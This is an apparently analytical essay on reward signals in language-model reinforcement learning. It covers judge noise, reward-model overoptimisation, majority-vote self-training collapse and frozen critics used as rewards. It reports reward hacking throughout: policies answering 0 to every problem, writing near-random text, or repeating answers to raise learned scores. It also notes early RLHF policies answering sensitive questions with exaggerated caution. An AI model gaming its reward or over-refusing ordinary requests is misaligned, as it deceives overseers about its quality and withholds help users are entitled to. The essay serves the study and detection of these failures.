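The binary variance formula still holds for a judge that only passes or fails outputs, but $p$ becomes the chance of passing the judge. Suppose eight answers are equally good and the judge randomly passes each with a probability of 0.9. The expected variance is $0.9\times0.1\times7/8\approx0.079$, and 57 per cent of groups will have mixed verdicts. A program would give all eight answers the same mark, so they wouldn't change the policy, but the judge's mixed verdicts produce advantages that look informative and are entirely noise.

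This also weakens filtering by variance. The rule in *RAGEN-2* keeps the prompts with the most variance in the batch, so it will keep some even if none of the variance reflects quality. When a judge assigns the rewards, the rule may favour the prompts on which the judge is least consistent. Tai and colleagues saw small differences between repeated judgments and therefore used RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not magnify them.

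*RAGEN-2* does contain a bound that includes noise. If grading the same output repeatedly gives scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the ratio of true gradient to error for a group of $G$ is at most $\sqrt{G\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}/\sigma$. But the observed variance includes the noise, so this limit never falls below $\sqrt G$, even when the scores are pure noise. Since noise averages out of the true gradient, the same proof gives a tighter limit:

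$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}\;\le\;\sqrt{G}\;\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)-\sigma^2}}{\sigma}$$

For eight outputs from a policy whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is about 2.1 if repeated gradings of the same output have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.04, and zero if $\sigma$ is 0.05. A developer can estimate $\sigma$ by having the judge grade some outputs several times.

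The mutual-information check carries over most easily because it uses no reward. It might be especially useful with rubrics, where a policy could learn a polished, general answer that meets the wording of most criteria whatever the question. The judge's mean score would then stay high while retrieval accuracy fell. None of these experiments tested that use. Anyone who tries it should record the value before training and keep the same number of prompts in each batch, because retrieval gets harder as the batch grows.

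## Rewards that keep rising while true quality falls

A learned reward can separate outputs clearly and still favour the wrong ones. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a language model answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times and kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", at 0.23. The highest out of a hundred was an answer about a tornado, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judges, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

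### Measuring the fall with a simulated ground truth

Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, because collecting enough human judgements to track such a failure closely would have been expensive. They used this model to label the preferred output in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO on a small model's scores and scored the same outputs with the large model. The Princeton experiments on reward variance later used the same design.

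They plotted both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, the true reward, counted from its starting value, followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further training counteracts that improvement. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. It falls back to its starting value at $ed^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

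Here is the curve for the illustrative values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$. The last column assumes that the learned reward rises linearly with $d$. This is roughly what Gao and his co-authors saw, although they found no formula that fitted the learned scores well.

| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 2.24 |
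| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 | 5.00 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 6.08 |

The true reward curve is flat near its peak. Between KL divergences of 10 and 35, the true reward stays above 0.85 while the learned reward almost doubles. Stopping a little early or late therefore lowers the true reward only slightly, but the learned reward does not show where the peak is.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be far too strict or too loose for another. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though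 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the learned score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then one extra point of learned score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

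The related formula for picking the best of $n$ outputs passed a harder test than the one for reinforcement learning. It was chosen from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula implies an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot hold at the very start. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

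The same rise and fall occurs with rubrics. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240, while the learned score kept rising to 72 per cent and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The true score therefore fell by only about 3 points, compared with 22 points in a science run.

### A second reward model trained on other data

Developers of real systems have no large model that is right by definition. Researchers at Anthropic described a check that doesn't need one in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other model only to monitor the policy. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000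 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

The policy may still be improving despite such a gap. If the training score rises by 2 points and the watching score by 1, only half the recorded gain is suspect. A fall in the watching score is a more serious sign.

Some errors leave no gap at all. Write the two scores as

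$$r_1=q+c+u_1,\qquad r_2=q+c+u_2$$

where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is an error that both models make and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are errors of their own. The difference is $u_1-u_2$, and $c$ cancels. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that shared failures make the experiment inconclusive, and their own data contain a likely source of one. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Two models trained on halves of the same data would probably both learn to reward such links.

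The researchers also compared the policy's scores with those of the human comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores had moved to the extreme upper end, where the reward model had been trained on few examples. Policies from that stage of the project often answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. This comparison doesn't need a second reward model, and it can show which of several goals the training has pushed too far.

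### Why the reward model loses accuracy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain overoptimisation as a shift in distribution. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of outputs from the starting policy, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_1}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

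where $y_w$ is the output people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A few thousand steps later, the policy writes different outputs, and the best fit for the old ones need not be the best for the new. More labels of the old kind do not cure this if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. A straight line fitted to a curve between 0 and 1 can be very accurate there and hopeless at 5, however many points one collects between 0 and 1.

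Their remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs and give more weight to those that the current policy $\pi_i$ would be more likely to write:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If each output in a pair has become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. Retraining the reward model after every update would take too long, so the policy is trained in two or three stages and the reward model is retrained between them. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference answers after three stages, using a larger reward model as ground truth.

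| Policy and task | Ordinary training | With retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs (with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points) and the others each report one, but all six comparisons show a difference in the same direction. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since a method that trains directly on the preference data reached 64.8 per cent.

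It is less clear whether the correction for distribution shift produced the gains, because Ackermann and colleagues also restarted the KL penalty from the latest policy at each new stage. In a single-run ablation, ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5, and the full method reached 68.6 with two stages and 71.7 with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. To limit noise, they also raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely would then count only about 1.1 times as much, so the reward model learned from almost equally weighted data. These results are weak evidence for the distribution-shift argument, though it may well be right.

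Labelling the policy's current outputs addresses the shift more directly. In a controlled comparison at Anthropic, two reward models learned from the same number of comparisons, but only one model's data included outputs from later policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with that model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each retraining but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. By their formula, covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward, so with $\beta=0.2$ and $d=10$ the second stage adds 1.39, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.58.

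Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went further and updated the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. Their Google DeepMind system also chose pairs of outputs about which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 human choices, simulated by a large reward model, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Even with fresh labels, earlier versions of such online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that updates the policy, so a collapse under a learned reward does not always mean that the reward model is out of date.

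### Looking for overoptimisation without ground truth

Several reward models or judges can score the same outputs, and a developer can treat disagreement among them as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a warning can detect. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where all judges share $c$ and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

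$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average score})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Suppose each of five judges has an error variance of 0.05. If their errors are independent, disagreement is 0.04 and the average score has an error variance of 0.01. If 0.04 of each judge's error variance is shared across the panel, disagreement falls to 0.008, a fifth of its previous level, while the error variance of the average rises to 0.042, about four times as high. Averaging the five scores then reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent judges would.

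Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of judges' scores alone can reveal an error the judges share, so adding more judges of the same kind does not help. If five judges all give an answer 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.4 with every judge scoring it 0.5 too high. Training makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward answers the judges overrate. With normally distributed errors, the largest overestimate among $K$ candidates grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7.

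A stronger judge can serve as an outside reference, but its random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the judges on the panel. The proposed solution is to use two references whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers and a judge from outside the panel. Afrin and Shihab also cite 2022 work by Gleave and Irving, in which the uncertainty estimated from disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual errors.

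Other researchers look inside a single reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to compress each output into a small internal representation $h$ that keeps mainly what predicts human preference. They record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these representations for the starting policy's outputs, and measure how far a new output lies from them:

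$$D^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

If the representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, and the method flags an output when a distance that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. About 1 per cent of ordinary outputs will therefore be flagged, so the warning signal is a share of flagged outputs well above that. Across four language models and 15 data sets, Miao and colleagues found that outputs exploiting the reward model were clearly separated from the starting policy's outputs, while the trained policy's normal outputs stayed near them.

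GPT-4 labeled the exploits, so the method may miss faults that GPT-4 also misses. The distance measures novelty, not quality, so it could cause false alarms when a policy learns something good that the starting policy never did. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks at the policy's internal states instead. In one comparison, these differed markedly between eight outputs that exploited a reward model and eight normal ones. Sixteen outputs can suggest a signal but are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

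The best detection figures come from *EvalStop* (2026), which uses outside information, namely scores on separate evaluations, to decide when to stop a training run. In simulation, 98 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it raised false alarms on 1.5 per cent of healthy runs. Of two simpler rules, one raised far too many false alarms and the other found only half as many failures as *EvalStop*.

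The figure of 98 per cent depends on how common failures are. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, the detector catches a share $s$ of those, and it wrongly stops a share $f$ of the healthy ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If both published figures count runs, a precision of 98 per cent at $f=0.015$ is possible only if at least 42 per cent of the simulated runs were failures. On a platform where 5 per cent of runs fail, only 78 per cent of the detector's alarms would be correct at the same $f$, even if it caught every failure. The detector would still be useful if someone checked each flagged run before deleting it.

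### The policy's own vote as the reward

Some developers compute the reward from the policy's own answers instead of using a separate scorer. In majority voting, the policy attempts a problem several times, and an output gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. The most common answer is often right, so at first the reward tends to favour correct outputs.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem. At first, accuracy on three held-out competitions rose about as fast as in a run that used the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of the other run's final accuracy, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy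 had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar run in which the text before the answer still made sense. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and for another problem it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both. Every attempt gave the same answer, so the reward was 1.0.

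The spread of rewards looks normal until all the attempts agree. If 20 of 32 attempts agree, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.48, whether those 20 are right or wrong.

### When reward and entropy are the same measurement

When attempts are rewarded for matching the most common answer, a falling entropy curve may add no information to a rising reward curve, though the two can seem to support each other. If a share $m$ of the attempts gives the most common answer, the mean reward is $m$. Min-entropy, a standard form of entropy that depends only on the likeliest outcome, is $-\log m$. Both are calculated from $m$, so when agreement rises from 20 of 32 attempts to all 32, the reward rises from 0.625 to 1 and the min-entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.

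When the reward is the policy's confidence, the overlap is plainer still. One such reward is the negative of the average token entropy:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

When the reward is negative token entropy, the reward and entropy curves show the same measurement with opposite signs, and neither measures correctness. If entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the mean reward rises from −0.5 to −0.1, apart from small differences in how the code averages over outputs of different lengths.

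Under majority voting, token entropy is partly separate from the reward, because the vote counts only final answers. But it is hard to interpret. Shafayat and colleagues found very high entropy in the collapsed outputs they examined, whereas He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority voting lowered entropy faster than training on true answers did.

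They compared five rewards of this kind on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, after tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | What raises it | How the policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole output | Predictable tokens, and fewer of them | Very short answers |
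| Negative average token entropy | Predictable tokens | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | Predictable tokens | Repetition |

The short answers and the repetition follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.005, so rewarding the probability of the whole output favors short answers. Rewarding low average entropy favors repetition instead. Ten tokens with an entropy of 1 have an average of 1, but adding 90 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with an entropy of 0.01, lowers the average to 0.11. Response length would therefore reveal either failure, even though the reward would look excellent.

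### How long the gains last

Majority voting strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers. If a share $p$ of its attempts gives that answer, and each round of training runs to its optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls towards the previous round's policy, the next share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda}+1-p}$$

With $\lambda=1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent over three rounds, while a correct answer that started at 30 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that the policy's most likely answer approaches a probability of 1 whether or not it is correct.

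He et al. tested this by training on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the policy became more confident in its initial answer. When they trained on a full data set, nearly every combination of settings eventually made the policy worse, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same failure with majority-vote rewards in three Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

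In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority vote was wrong on every one, but accuracy on two outside competitions had improved. A reward that is wrong about every training problem therefore doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse elsewhere.

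*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers the explanation that training on more problems strengthens a shared shortcut. Every problem pushes on a parameter that shifts all answers the same way, for instance towards 0, whereas only one problem pushes on a parameter that affects that problem alone. The model did not collapse when the researchers removed the shared direction from its output, but it did when they restored that direction. They also describe an opposing effect, in which becoming surer on one problem helps on others, so more data need not always do harm.

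The timing of collapse also depends on the model. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the point when the reward's accuracy drops below 1 per cent. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from later training on true answers. Measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth of the computation of that training. Their definition requires correct answers to calculate the reward's accuracy, although they present the measure as a test that needs none.

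A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop a run. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopping when accuracy on these peaked gave nearly the best accuracy on every other test set. They also had the starting model vote once on every problem and stored the results as fixed labels. Training on these labels was stable and did about as well as continual voting at its peak. With fixed labels, a policy can agree with itself completely and still receive no reward, so reward and entropy become separate measurements again, although any wrong labels are never corrected.

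A developer without reference answers can still count how often the same final answer appears across different problems. This check would have exposed the model that answered 0 to everything, but it would miss a policy that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each problem.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a policy to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Rewarding the policy based on its own judgements of its answers, made in response to a separate prompt, worked better than rewarding it for confidence. The accuracy of these judgements dropped around step 200, as it does before a collapse, but then recovered to above one half, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. A rule that ended training at the first drop in reward accuracy would have stopped a run that was still improving.

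## A frozen critic used as the reward: testing it on later policies

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a well-trained value critic, which normally supplies only a baseline, and used its predictions as the only reward. The critic had learned from true outcomes, not from the policy's own votes or confidence. Because the policy kept changing after the critic was frozen, they tested how well the critic's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones in the outputs of many policies.

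### How the critic became the reward

The critic came from an ordinary PPO run, in which a 4-billion-parameter model practised on the DAPO mathematics problems. A program marked each answer 1 or 0, and the critic learned to predict that mark from every point in the text:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})\approx\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,\,y_{\le t})$$

Li and colleagues trained the critic on 563,200 marked outputs over 800 steps. They then started new runs with the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, which they kept frozen. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization, although it uses the frozen critic as a reward learned in advance.

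An output's score $v$ is the critic's prediction at the last token, even if the output has hit the length limit. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (a correlation of −0.43), and a policy could exploit this by writing less. The reward therefore includes a correction $b(\ell)$ for length $\ell$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v-b(\ell)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

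Li and colleagues fitted both using 512 marked outputs from the starting policy. They measured the effect of length separately among correct and incorrect answers, so that the correction would not hide the fact that long answers are more often wrong. They set $\tau=0.5215$, which rewards 53.5 per cent of the outputs, the same share that the program had marked correct. The rule agreed with the program on 93.4 per cent of these outputs, which may slightly overstate its accuracy because it was fitted to the same outputs.

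The critic also remains the baseline, so the advantage at token $t$ is $\hat r-V(x,y_{\le t})$ before normalisation. If the critic scores a half-written answer 0.6, the advantage there is 0.4 if the finished answer passes the threshold and −0.6 if it does not.

### AUC and explained variance

Suppose a policy makes five attempts at one problem. The critic scores the two correct attempts 0.9 and 0.6 and the three failed ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each correct attempt with each failed one gives six pairs, and the critic scores the correct attempt higher in five of them, so its AUC (area under the curve) on this problem is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Within-problem AUC is the average AUC over all problems that have both correct and failed attempts.

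Overall AUC pools the attempts from all problems, which makes it much easier to score well. Suppose a critic gives 0.9 to all eight attempts at an easy problem, seven of them correct, and 0.1 to all eight attempts at a hard problem, one of them correct. Its overall AUC is 0.875, counting ties as half, but its within-problem AUC is only 0.5 because its scores separate the easy problem from the hard one without separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. The real critic behaved much like this when given only the first 256 tokens of an answer, with an overall AUC of 0.958 and a within-problem AUC of 0.526. With 4,096 tokens, its within-problem AUC rose to 0.836.

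Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the variation in the true marks $z$:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(z-v)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}$$

In the five-attempt example, the marks have a variance of 0.24. The errors are 0.1, 0.4, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.138, so explained variance is 0.42. Tripling every score would leave AUC at 0.83 but lower explained variance to −0.39. Adding 0.5 to every score would change neither measure, but all five attempts would then pass a threshold of 0.52.

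Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *EVPO* that, under simple assumptions about the errors, a critic is a better baseline than the average reward exactly when its explained variance is positive. A critic that supplies the reward must also distinguish better from worse attempts at the same problem. The critic that gives 0.9 to one problem and 0.1 to the other has an explained variance of 0.56, but it would reward every attempt at the first and none at the second, so the policy could not learn which attempts were better.

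### Nine critics and ten policies

Li and colleagues cross-tested nine versions of the critic, saved every 100 steps, on ten versions of the policy from the same steps (with a second one from step 600). Each policy made 32 attempts at each of the same 512 problems, producing 16,384 outputs, and every critic scored all of them. Because the problems were fixed, a difference between policies could not come from easier questions. The table averages each critic's results over the ten policies.

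| Critic from step | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Explained variance | Best threshold | Precision at 0.5215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.467 | 0.956 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.776 | 0.460 | 0.462 | 0.796 |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 0.521 | 1.082 | 0.540 |
| 400 | 0.933 | 0.797 | 0.568 | 0.809 | 0.683 |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.796 | 0.593 | 0.757 | 0.673 |
| 600 | 0.935 | 0.793 | 0.537 | 0.469 | 0.819 |
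| 700 | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.688 | 0.554 | 0.859 |
| 800 (the frozen critic) | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.875 |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.721 | 0.699 | 0.862 |

Precision is the share of outputs scoring above 0.5215 that are correct. The critics got steadily better at ranking attempts, and even the first did far better than the rule of preferring the shorter answer, whose within-problem AUC was 0.583. The frozen critic ranked late policies' outputs slightly better than early ones', with an overall AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.94. This is reassuring, but the critic had trained on the late outputs most recently.

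Across the nine critics, explained variance had a correlation of 0.98 with within-problem AUC, or 0.91 when Li and colleagues used the values logged during training. They recommend it as an indicator of a critic's quality because PPO code can log it without extra scoring. But both quantities rose as training went on, and the step number alone has a correlation of 0.96 with within-problem AUC, so the result is weaker evidence than the high correlation suggests. A better test would include critics that had become worse, to see whether explained variance fell along with within-problem AUC.

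The best threshold does not follow the ranking. Between steps 200 and 300, AUC and explained variance both improved, but the best threshold jumped from 0.46 to 1.08 and precision at a threshold of 0.5215 fell from 0.80 to 0.54. A general upward shift in the scores would have this effect and would not show up in AUC or explained variance. A developer who switched to a newer, better critic but kept the old threshold could therefore reward nearly everything. The developer has to refit the threshold for each critic, using outputs from the policy that critic will train.

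The stored outputs also have to resemble what the policy will write. Li and colleagues cut long answers off at 1,024 tokens and compared the critic's scores with how the full answers turned out. Explained variance was 0.55 and precision 0.88, but they fell to −0.49 and 0.21 when the policy had to stop at 1,024 tokens. The critic was probably predicting whether an answer would be correct if it continued, and under the real limit 99.3 per cent of answers never finished. In a run with that limit, accuracy at the full length fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

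### Training against the frozen critic

All ten policies in the cross-test had learned from true marks rather than the frozen critic's scores, and only one was later than the critic. Li and colleagues therefore also applied the critic to outputs from the new runs, 1,024 at a time. In the two critic-rewarded runs they checked, overall AUC changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps, and neither trend was statistically significant.

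This rules out a rapid loss of ranking ability but not a slow one. The second trend has a standard error of about 0.008, so the true decline could be steeper than the 0.010 per 100 steps they measured in a run that failed. Overall AUC also would not show if the critic had become worse at comparing attempts but still recognised hard problems.

The threshold drifted during training. At the start, the critic rewarded 0.5 to 1 percentage point more outputs than were correct, and by step 300 this excess had grown to about 5 points. The share of correct answers on the training problems rose only from about 52 per cent to 53 or 54, so the mean reward went up by 5 or 6 points, but only 1 or 2 of those reflected more correct answers. Refitting the threshold every 100 steps would need only 512 marks each time, compared with the 102,400 outputs the policy writes in that period, but Li and colleagues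 did not try this. In a run that used true marks for a random half of the outputs, the excess at the end was 1.3 points.

After 300 steps, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 41.1 per cent with the frozen critic, 41.3 with half the true marks and 41.8 with all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the critic matches supervised training. However, the starting policy already scored 40.0, so even true marks added less than 2 points, and such small gains make it hard to tell two good rewards apart. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the three critic-rewarded runs averaged 72.3 per cent over their last ten evaluations, slightly below the starting policy's 73.6, while PPO with true marks averaged 74.7. Training stayed stable for over 300 steps, unlike in many runs against learned rewards, but the results do not show that the critic can teach a policy much.

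The new runs needed 28 per cent less time per step because they did not train the critic. But the PPO run that produced the critic took 901 GPU-hours, and a 300-step run with the frozen critic saves about 107. Freezing therefore saves compute overall mainly when a developer already has the critic or can use it for many runs.

### What the threshold prevented

Li and colleagues also tried using the critic's score as the reward without a threshold. They varied the strength of the length correction, measured as the correction's spread within a group relative to the score gap between right and wrong answers. The accuracies are for the 30 problems of AIME 2026, on which the starting policy scored 21.2 per cent.

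| Reward | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no length correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Score, correction of 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Score, correction of 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Score, correction of 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Corrected score with threshold (mean of three runs) | −2 to −7% | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| True marks | About 0% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

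The policy learned to write less with the raw score and more with the strongest correction. The last of the four runs reached the highest accuracy, then lost everything it had gained. A threshold helps because an answer that passes it earns nothing extra for a higher score. However, the policy can still get wrong answers past the threshold, as the 5-point excess suggests.

The usual logs did not show the decline in the run with the strongest correction. Entropy was 0.322 at the peak and 0.312 near the end, and the critic's mean score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of correct answers throughout. Meanwhile, the policy repeated its answer more and more. The average response stated its answer 1.8 times at the start, 4.1 times at the peak and 68 times by step 250, when 91 per cent of responses never finished their reasoning. Held-out accuracy showed the decline, and a count of unfinished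 responses would have too, but the count of repeated answers showed what the policy was doing.

### A feedback model that learns with the policy

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues against freezing the critic, though its critic is a language model that writes advice and gives no scores. The paper's system, ECHO, trains agents on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. The policy makes one attempt, which a separate, fixed evaluator scores between 0 and 1. The critic then writes eight pieces of advice, and the policy makes a new attempt with each. Both models train with GRPO, the policy on the scores of its new attempts and the critic on the improvement its advice produced.

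Plain improvement, $s_r-s_o$, treats a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 like a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, though the second is usually harder. ECHO gives each point of improvement a weight of $1/(1-s+\eta)$, which grows as the score $s$ approaches 1. Adding up these weights from the old score $s_o$ to the new score $s_r$ gives the reward

$$r_c=\int_{s_o}^{s_r}\frac{ds}{1-s+\eta}=\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}$$

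With $\eta=0.1$, as in the experiments, the first rise earns 0.05 and the second 0.29.

Much of this difference disappears in training. All eight pieces of advice concern the same first attempt, so $s_o$ cancels in GRPO's advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the difference in scale between groups. Within a group, ECHO's reward still makes advice that leads to a perfect result stand out more from advice that leads to a nearly perfect one. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, plain improvement gives advantages of −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93, while ECHO's reward gives −1.31, 0.18 and 1.12. Without this reward, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 3.3 points lower on the shopping task and 4.3 points lower on the science task.

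Freezing the feedback model did more damage:

| Model and task | No feedback model | Frozen | Trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shopping | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, household tasks | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
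| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Training the feedback model helped in all eight comparisons. On the science task, using a frozen feedback model was much worse than using none. The policy's typical mistakes changed during training, so the frozen model's advice may have gone stale. But the frozen model seems to have been the original language model, which had never been trained to give advice, so the comparison also measures the value of that training. A feedback model that trained for half the run and then stopped would separate the two effects. The shopping curves suggest some staleness, since the version with frozen feedback did well early and fell behind later.

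### Fixed scores or current ones

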